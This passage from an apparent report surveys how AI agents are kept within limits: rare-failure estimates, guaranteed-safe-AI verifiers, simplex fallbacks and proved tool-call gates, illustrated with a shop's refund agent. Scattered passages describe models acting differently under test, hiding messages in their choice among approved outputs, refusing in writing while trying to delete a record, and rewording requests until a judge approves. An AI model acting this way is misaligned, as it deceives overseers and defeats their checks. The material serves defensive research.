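Kim and colleagues' method needs no access to the weights, but the inputs have to follow a template. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems, noted which values led to wrong answers, and sampled those values more often. For one template, this reduced the number of runs needed for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by a factor of 156. The gain was large because failures cluster. In one juggling problem, 82 percent of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method would suit the shop's web form better than its emails,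 which don't follow a template.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to commercial frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RareTrap, estimates the probability of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. To get a precisely defined input distribution, RareTrap draws random numbers and converts them into tokens using another model's embeddings. The prompts therefore have little in common with what users write, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

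### What breaks the guarantee

A limit on the failure rate for last month's emails may not hold for next month's. If no kind of email becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, but the shop rarely knows in advance how much more common any kind will become. Because failures cluster, a small change in what customers ask can greatly change the failure rate.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI measured how well sampling predicts failures after release. It took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to count misbehaviour. It then compared the predicted rates with those after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.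 The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5.

These figures suggest that ordinary shifts in use are manageable for a large chatbot, at least from one release to the next. They are less informative about a small shop's chatbot or a sudden change such as a product recall. VALID's limit does not depend on the input distribution, and smoothing computes a new guarantee for each input. The other methods depend on detecting changes in the distribution, which a later section covers.

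Suppose one email in a million contains a phrase that always produces an improper refund. The shop meets its one-in-a-million target, but an adversarial customer who discovers the phrase succeeds every time. Finding such a phrase doesn't always take much skill. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. An attacker can also repeat the same request. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 percent.

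Only VALID and smoothing bound the probability of a failure, and both do so narrowly. VALID's bound holds for every prompt but limits the probability of only one exact reply. Smoothing applies only to limited changes to a given input. Developers can use estimates of rare failures only to decide where to look for weaknesses.

**Dependent trials.** In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent trials. If the shop tests 3,000 emails that are all variations on 30 messages, it may have little more than 30 independent trials, which puts the limit at about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Drawing emails at random from the whole inbox avoids this problem, but it doesn't correct for testing many versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on fresh emails, and each has a failure rate exactly at the 95 percent limit. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one version will show no failures.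 The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version on a new set of emails.

**Judge models make mistakes.** If a judge catches only 60 percent of failures, a clean record over n trials supports a limit of 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. But that correction requires knowing the judge's recall on the failures this agent produces, which nobody has seen yet. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 also produces 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, and people have to check them all before calling the record clean.

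False alarms can also make a lower limit unsound. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues counted any reply that named one of three software packages as help with hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One such reply warned that hacking is illegal and offered a package for general "network-related tasks". It is debatable whether that reply is harmful, and the soundness of the limit depends on whether it is. None of the methods corrects the judge's errors. The shop avoids such errors only for properties that a program can check exactly, such as the total refunded on an order.

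A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so a clean record may show only how the model behaves in tests. Williams and colleagues reduce this risk by testing with real conversations, which GPT-5-series models identified as tests about as rarely as they identified real traffic as tests. This is harder for an agent with tools. For example, a refund it issues in a test must not move any money, and a capable model might notice that.

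Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to include every input that could occur in deployment, however rarely, and estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. An input that triggers bad behaviour would then contribute to the estimate even if no tester ever found it. But this would require estimating extremely small probabilities accurately, and the methods already perform poorly at one in a billion on four-layer models.

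VALID does not depend on how the general model behaves in tests, because it checks every reply during operation and its proof makes no assumption about the model's intentions. A deceptive model could still send customers only text that the guide scores as plausible, but a false promise of a refund can easily meet that condition.

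## Proving the software around a model instead of the model

A developer can also prove properties of a model's outputs instead of the model itself. In a proposal known as guaranteed safe AI, a frontier model suggests a plan, a controller or a piece of software, and nobody acts on it until a verifier has proved that it meets a safety specification. The proof concerns only the suggestion, so it doesn't limit how large or opaque the model can be.

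### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

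The head-on rule for ACAS Xu only linked a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, engineers can write rules about outcomes, such as a blackout. Closed-loop verification already checks such rules for small controllers, using equations of motion as the world model. The verifier can either prove that a failure is impossible or give a sound upper limit on its probability, but passing a set of tests is not enough.

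In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a research programme for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build such a system, which he called a gatekeeper. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other models would train a controller and search for a proof that it is safe. A small, formally verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller. Alternatively, the gatekeeper could check each action just before the controller takes it.

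One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires the probability of harm to be below one in 10,000, counting only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway, but a controller that did nothing during a preventable blackout would satisfy the specification.

### One decision on a power grid

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's candidates for an early demonstration. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz, and a large enough fall can cause a blackout. The following example uses invented numbers and a far simpler model than a real grid would need.

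Let x be the shortfall in frequency, in hertz. The specification requires x to stay below 0.5. An AI agent controls a set of batteries, and the world model predicts the shortfall one step later:

x_next = 1.1x + a + w

Here a is the effect of the agent's order, and w is the unpredicted change in supply and demand, which lies between −0.03 and 0.03. The factor of 1.1 represents equipment that disconnects as the frequency falls, which worsens the shortfall. A simple trusted controller can release reserve power to reduce the shortfall by up to 0.07 per step.

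The gatekeeper has to keep the shortfall x at or below 0.4, rather than wait until it reaches 0.5, because 0.4 is the largest shortfall the reserve can contain. If x is 0.45, the reserve may leave it at 1.1 × 0.45 − 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.455, which is slightly larger. If x is 0.4, the same calculation gives exactly 0.4.

Suppose x is 0.3 and the agent proposes charging the batteries while electricity is cheap, with a = 0.05. The next shortfall would be between 0.35 and 0.41. The verifier rejects the order because the reserve might not be able to recover from 0.41, even though 0.41 is within the specification. The agent then proposes charging at half the rate, which would put the shortfall between 0.325 and 0.385, so the verifier approves. If no order passes in time, the trusted controller takes over.

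If the reserve can contain the shortfall now, and each approved order keeps it that way, the grid stays safe indefinitely. This guarantee doesn't depend on why the agent proposed an order, so it holds even if the agent is malicious. A malicious agent could still run up costs by choosing the most expensive orders that pass.

### Certificates that are hard to find and easier to check

The limit of 0.4 comes from a simple barrier certificate, a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions that, in their simplest form, are:

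1. B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state.
2. B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B is still at most δ one step later, whatever the disturbance.

The three numbers must satisfy γ ≤ δ < η. The value of B then starts at or below δ and can never rise above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the grid under its trusted controller, B(x) = x works with γ = 0.2, δ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, provided the shortfall starts at 0.2 or less.

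A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a resting point. It is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Without disturbances, the reserve turns a shortfall of x into max(0, 1.1x − 0.07), which is smaller than x when 0 < x < 0.7. The shortfall is therefore a Lyapunov function below 0.7.

Nobody can guess such a function for a grid with thousands of interacting variables, but a neural network can learn one. Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding it, so a powerful, untrusted AI system can do the search while people rely only on the checker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

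The check can still take a lot of computation, because the third condition has to hold for every state. Alavi and colleagues explain that existing methods for learned certificates often sample the states densely, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten values for each of 20 variables already give 10²⁰ combinations.

Alavi and colleagues' own method works for monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable later. In some traffic networks, for example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number on another. In a monotone system, the worst case in a box of states is always at its top corner, so checking that corner covers the whole box. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network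 with 1,000.

Many systems are not monotone. One can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but this adds variables and can loosen the bounds. *Power System CBFs* (2026) finds that earlier work on power grids either tested its learned certificates without proving them or used simplified grid models.

### The case for checking outputs

Supporters argue that a proof covers even the inputs that testers didn't think of. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

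They also expect a world model to be simpler than the AI system it helps to check. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. A gatekeeper needs only the rules to reject an illegal move. Developers can also reuse the world model and the specification when they replace the AI system. Regulators can read and challenge the assumptions, whereas a good score on a safety test gives them much less to examine.

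### Is an accurate world model any easier?

Critics reply that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of a Mars mission to software.

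Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who uses a world model still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's coauthors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can also be sound without being precise. It can allow for more possibilities than will occur, as long as it leaves out none that could. The range for w in the grid example does this, so the demand forecast doesn't have to be exact as long as its error never exceeds 0.03.

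But if a large power station fails and w reaches 0.1, the proof no longer applies. Widening the range to ±0.1 would make the model sound again, but the reserve could not then be guaranteed to contain a shortfall, so the gatekeeper could approve nothing. A commenter on Ammann's post makes this objection in general terms, calling it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to prove anything useful. Whether they can depends on the system. The grid's operators could buy more reserve, but many social systems have no equivalent.

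Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 92 percent for a day and about 55 percent for a week. Engineers would also need a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to measure for events that have never happened.

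They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. The same commenter objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee depends on the world model, so it makes sense to check whether the model is still accurate.

### Harms that resist description

Some harms are difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving DNA synthesis machines a gatekeeper that rejects sequences whose risk of harmful use is too high. Dickson argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

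Ammann proposes testing only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. The gatekeeper would reject every sequence that might enable entry, including some useful gene therapies. This avoids simulating the whole body but still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It would also miss other routes to harm, such as one Dickson mentions, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools.

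Misinformation is harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context and a chatbot's developers cannot know who will read a reply. Ammann largely concedes this. She considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for well-understood systems without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

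A gate can limit the refund agent's refunds without modeling what customers think, but a gate that blocks misleading emails would have to predict what each customer will believe.

An approved output could also contain a hidden message. If 1,000 battery schedules would pass the verifier, an agent can convey about 10 bits by choosing among them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the agent can choose only whether to give the answer or refuse. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so developers would have to specify a rule for choosing one, such as the lowest cost, or accept a limited amount of hidden information.

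### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan set aside £18 million for one non-profit to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper, including models that build world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers. Up to five teams received funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

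ARIA cancelled this part in November 2025, before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme wanted to develop would soon arrive without its help, and that it probably would not have selected any team. The programme would instead build tools for those models to use.

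By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director and published a new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It confirms that the £18 million went to tools and gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann judged that a timely agreement had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

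The tools are meant to let many AI agents write software, models and proofs together while people review the specifications. The first application is cybersecurity, partly because results arrive faster there than in physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Hardware and the control of physical infrastructure are planned for later, as the tools improve.

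The stated reasons for the change do not include a gatekeeper failing in a trial. The change supports the proponents' prediction that AI would soon do much of the proving. It does less to address Dickson's expectation that the main difficulty would be modelling the physical world. Grid control, a leading example in 2024, is now a later goal. Most of the new work concerns what models produce instead of the models themselves, however much of it counts as AI safety research.

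### What a proof about AI-written code establishes

Software suits this approach because engineers can often describe a program's behaviour exactly. Suppose the shop asks a frontier model to write the program that limits refunds, with a proof that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the price paid. If a trusted checker accepts the proof, the program respects the limit for every possible sequence of requests, even if the model was careless or deceptive. Passing tests doesn't guarantee this, because a model can write code that works only in the cases likely to be tested.

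The result still depends on several things outside the proof:

- **The specification.** A program that refuses every refund also never exceeds the limit. If the model wrote the specification too, a person needs to check that it expresses what the shop wanted.
- **The surroundings.** The price in the database must be right, and the agent must have no other way to pay. The compiler and the processor must also work as assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
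- **Everything the specification omits.** The program could respect the limit and also send customers' addresses to a stranger.

Existing software can sometimes serve as a specification. When a model translates a program from one language to another, the developer can require the new version to behave like the old one. This requirement catches translation errors but preserves mistakes in the original, so Dalrymple and colleagues would also require a proof that the new program lacks certain kinds of security flaws.

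In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, a problem ARIA hopes AI will solve. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA asks teams to build important security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. These attacks can reveal wrong assumptions or missing requirements even when the proof is correct.

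A proof about one program gives no evidence that the model that wrote it is honest or that its next program will be correct. The shop can demand a new proof for each program, but the agent's emails have no specification to check them against. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A developer could also turn a model that only writes software into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

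Developers can avoid relying on the model during operation if they can extract what it has learned as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes doing this with a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method produced Python code for the network's algorithm, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The shop would still need the model to answer a customer's complaint, because that task, unlike addition, has no exact definition to prove the code against.

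## Putting a checked gate and a safe fallback around an agent

The shop cannot replace its model with verified code, but it can control which of the model's requests take effect. Engineers do the same with untrusted controllers in aircraft and robots by putting a gate between the controller and the machine and keeping a fallback ready. Developers can easily copy this layout for a language-model agent, but the guarantee is harder to reproduce because the gate has to intervene while the fallback can still prevent harm.

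### When the fallback has to take over

In a simplex architecture, a decision module switches control from an untrusted controller (also called the advanced controller) to a trusted fallback. Engineers have used this pattern in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents, using a rules engine as the decision module.

The decision module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if the fallback could still take over at the next check and keep the system safe, whatever the advanced controller does before then.

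Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The decision module checks the distance to an obstacle every half second. Suppose the obstacle is 41 metres away at one check. The car could still stop in time, so a module that considered only the current distance would leave the advanced controller in charge. By the next check the car has covered another 10 metres, and 31 metres is too short to stop in. The module therefore has to switch to the fallback at 50 metres.

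Even that is too late if the advanced controller can accelerate at 2 m/s². In half a second the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. It would then need another 44.1 metres to stop, so the module has to switch at 54.35 metres. Checking every 0.05 seconds would reduce this to 41.4 metres.

NASA researchers have proved a general version of this argument with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the framework that Slagel, White and colleagues describe in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, an engineer has to prove three things about a particular system:

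1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds there or the fallback could take over.
2. The advanced controller cannot make the system unsafe between two checks. If the monitor's condition fails, the fallback can still take over.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Their example is a vehicle driving towards a wall. As in their drone proof, the time between checks has a maximum. The only assumption about the advanced controller is a limit on its acceleration.

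### Checking the fallback during operation

In the original simplex architecture, someone has to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. No direct method exists for doing this when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking a backup plan at every step:

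1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also unverified, proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends with something the machine can safely do forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan or computes every state it could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
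5. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. A car would always have a checked plan for pulling over and stopping. Aircraft that cannot stop in midair could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. In one simulation, 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks had to cross a circle at the same time. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision module, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

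A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove, in a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always identifies it as safe.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The shield uses a model of the environment to compute the risk of every action in every state, and removes actions that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, where shields with risk limits of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 kept the agent at a distance from lava even while the agent was still learning. Computing a shield for a large problem takes a lot of computation, particularly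 when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces this computation by dividing the problem into smaller ones.

### What the guarantee needs from an agent

These methods all rely on the same conditions:

- The gate can observe the state of the system.
- It has a model of what each action could lead to.
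- It has enough time to check an action before the action takes effect.
- The fallback is safe in every state where the gate might use it.
- The untrusted component has no way around the gate.

**Observing the state.** The shop's database records prices, deliveries and earlier refunds, but not whether a customer has opened a parcel. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any gate can achieve with incomplete evidence. Take two situations, one in which a refund is proper and one in which it is not. Let α be the probability that the gate allows the improper refund and β the probability that it blocks the proper one. Let δ measure how well the evidence separates the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then:

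α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose honest and dishonest customers write similar emails, so that δ is 0.3. If the gate allows at most 5 percent of improper refunds, it has to block at least 65 percent of proper ones. A more capable model would not change this unless it could gather better evidence. The shop could instead inspect the returned parcel before deciding whether to issue the refund.

**Predicting the effects.** A gate that enforces a refund limit has to predict only the shop's accounts, and the shop knows exactly how a 30-euro refund changes them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that shielding does not suit language-model agents because nobody has a reliable model of their environments. That objection holds for effects such as a customer's reaction to an email, but not for payments.

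**Having enough time.** Timing is easier to handle for an agent than for a car, because a refund can wait while the decision module computes, but a car keeps moving. However, an agent may send two requests at once. If an order has 30 euros left to refund and the gate checks two 30-euro requests before either is paid, it could approve both. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that prevents this by reserving the operation before the payment software runs. If the software never reports whether the payment succeeded, the reservation stays in place, so the agent cannot simply try again.

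The gate has to check the agent's actions, because what the agent writes is an unreliable guide to what it does. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some refused in writing, then repeatedly read the database file and tried to run code to delete the record. A gate that checked only the written refusal would have let that code run. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it does not show how common this behavior is now.

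A safe fallback is the hardest condition to meet, because an agent that has promised a refund or carried out half of an exchange has no obvious safe way to stop, comparable to a car pulling over.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

The simplest gates for agents apply written rules to each tool call. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. One example rule checks before any bank transfer whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predetermined action or tell the model to reconsider.

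In tests with a robot agent, AgentSpec with handwritten rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers reviewed these as a user would and allowed 58 as harmless, so about 83 percent of the alarms were justified. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while an average coding task took 25 seconds.

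Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. For the robot agent, they report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are justified, but they also describe the 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would be recall. So it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4 percent of unsafe tasks or about 29 percent.

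One generated rule banned pouring altogether, which also stopped the robot from watering plants. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. For the coding agent, the rules stopped 87 percent of risky programs but tended to protect only the files named in the examples. A person should therefore review generated rules before the gate uses them.

Some rules must take earlier events into account. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), records which messages and documents could have influenced each action. A rule can then block an email that goes to an outsider, contains confidential data and depends on text from an untrusted source. At the shop, this could stop hidden instructions in one customer's email from making the agent send out another customer's address. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog,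 a logical language in which every evaluation ends with a definite answer. The answer is correct only if the recorded facts are correct and every action passes through the monitor.

### A proved gate for customer service

LeanGuard is the closest match to the refund agent. It encodes the enforceable parts of retail, airline and telecom policies as 45 rules in 583 lines of the proof language Lean. The rules check, for example, who owns an order, whether the customer has confirmed a change and whether the agent has already made it. LeanGuard also includes a proof that the gate allows a call only when the call satisfies the formal meaning of these rules. If a required fact is missing, the gate refuses the call.

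They tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to service agents. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each handled 278 conversations per setting:

| | No gate | Gate without explanation | Gate with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |
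| Refused actions later completed properly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

In the last column, the agents were told which rule they had broken and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. The remaining loss in completed tasks could be due to chance. Even with an explanation, the agents recovered from only 9 percent of refusals. Many of the other refused requests had no acceptable version.

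The developers also had Lean search for a similar call that the rules would allow. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, usually in about 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these cases, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the experiment did not test whether agents or customers would accept the corrections.

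On a second benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks on the agents from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. Much of this protection came from limiting the agents to reading data, which also reduced the share of harmless tasks they completed from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and the agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before.

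The proof depends on the rules expressing the original policy, which they may not, since a language model drafted them and people corrected them. It also depends on the software that supplies facts to the gate reporting them accurately. Sankar and colleagues expect a real deployment to record a customer's consent on a trusted confirmation screen. In the experiments, another language model simulated that screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, and in those cases the gate correctly applied the rule to a false fact.

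How much of a policy can be written as rules also depends on the business. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 policy checks in the benchmark's retail tools and 18 in its airline tools, although the airline policy is more complex. It suggests that airline rules combine in too many ways for the tools to check them all. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate added to the airline tools blocked a correct change to a basic-economy flight because the agent had not upgraded the cabin first.

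### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

If an agent is driving towards an obstacle, blocking its next command can cause the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a monitor together with a policy for getting out of trouble. Their system, ReGuard, estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

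V(z) = max over policies π of (min over times t of ℓ(sₜ))

Here z is the agent's information about the situation, sₜ is the state at time t, and ℓ is the margin before failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Before each action, ReGuard estimates the same quantity assuming the agent takes that action. If the result is positive, ReGuard lets the action proceed, and otherwise it substitutes an action of its own.

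In one test, an agent had to bring the total of a shopping cart below 50 dollars by removing at most five items. Suppose the items cost 40, 40, 30, 30, 30, 25 and 20 dollars. Removing the five most expensive leaves 45 dollars. If the agent starts by removing the 20-dollar item, the lowest total it can reach is 55 dollars. That first removal lowers the total and breaks no rule, but it makes failure certain. A gate that checked only the immediate result of each action would allow it.

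ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, which had no special training. Its advantage was clearer in a simple driving simulation, where it reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs when it chose every action itself. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model tested, did so in 40 percent. The same ReGuard model, which has a billion parameters, also improved the success of three agents at least as large when it took over only in danger.

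Pandya and colleagues also paired a separately trained recovery policy with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. This barely raised the success rate, because the monitor reacted too late for the recovery policy to help. A fallback added to an existing alarm can fail for the same reason as the careless module in the braking example.

ReGuard is laid out like simplex but lacks its guarantee. It still crashed or left the road in 19 percent of the runs in which it drove. Its monitor recognised only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail, and a simplex decision module has to identify these actions correctly. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that shows the consequences of each action.

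### Dividing the safety argument into layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover everything an agent might do wrong, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three layers, each with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it passes on. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if the residents need it:

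- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules. It rejects a visit during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot was approved. It cancels the visit to a room where a medical procedure is taking place.
- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

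Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption that the next one needs. The probability that all three guarantees hold is:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If we know only the separate probabilities, P(safe) is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. So if each of the three layers works 99 percent of the time, the system is safe at least 97 percent of the time, even if the layers' failures are related.

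These formulas are standard probability theory, but the numbers to put into them are hard to find. Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. If several layers rely on the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues treat both problems as open, and their paper is a position paper that reports no trial.

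The argument for three layers is strongest for robots. For the refund agent, one gate can enforce the refund limit, because the price, the earlier refunds and the receiving card are all available when the agent requests a payment. The shop might still want an earlier check that the agent has understood the request, but the gate can enforce the limit without it.

### Changing the model behind the gate

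Developers replace their models every few months, so the shop needs to know whether its safety argument still holds after an update. Bensalem and colleagues say their probabilities must be re-estimated for each new model. In their September 2026 paper, Wan and colleagues identify when this is unnecessary.

Many gates test one proposal at a time. Suppose a judge model wrongly approves 5 percent of improper refunds. If the agent keeps rewording its request and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. This can happen without any harmful intent, because agents normally try again after a refusal. Rewording does not help if the judge makes the same decision regardless of wording. A new agent model may find wordings that the old one never tried, so the 5 percent error rate measured with the old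 agent is weak evidence of the rate with the new one.

The alternative is to bound the probability that the whole set of allowed actions contains even one unsafe action. For the refund limit, the gate can compute this set before it reads the agent's request: any amount up to the price minus earlier refunds, paid to the original card. It makes no difference how many requests the agent sends or how it words them. Wan and colleagues prove that a bound on unsafe approvals holds for every possible model only if it is a bound of this kind. Over a series of decisions, the total risk is then:

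P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here αₜ is the probability that the set at decision t contains an unsafe action, and η is the risk that the fallback or the engineers' analysis of the system fails. With 1,000 decisions a day and an α of one in a million, the α terms add up to 0.1 percent a day. If the gate uses an exact calculation, these terms come only from errors in the records it reads. The original simplex architecture is a special case with one proposal per step and a fully observed state.

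The result also requires that the model has no other way to act and cannot influence the set with unverified claims. A gate that skipped the check whenever the model reported high confidence would lose the guarantee, because the next model might always report high confidence. The guarantee would also be lost if the agent could fill in the field that records a customer's consent.

A new model can still change how useful the system is. LeanGuard let no forbidden call through with any of the five models, but its effect on the task completion rate ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5. After a model update, the shop can keep its safety argument for the refund limit, but it has to measure again how often customers get what they need and how often any judge model makes mistakes.

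### Choosing a fallback for the refund agent

A gate can decide some of the agent's requests exactly, but each kind of request needs its own fallback:

| Request | What the gate can check | Fallback | Can the shop undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Total refunded, card, order status | Hold it for a clerk | Only if the customer or a bank cooperates |
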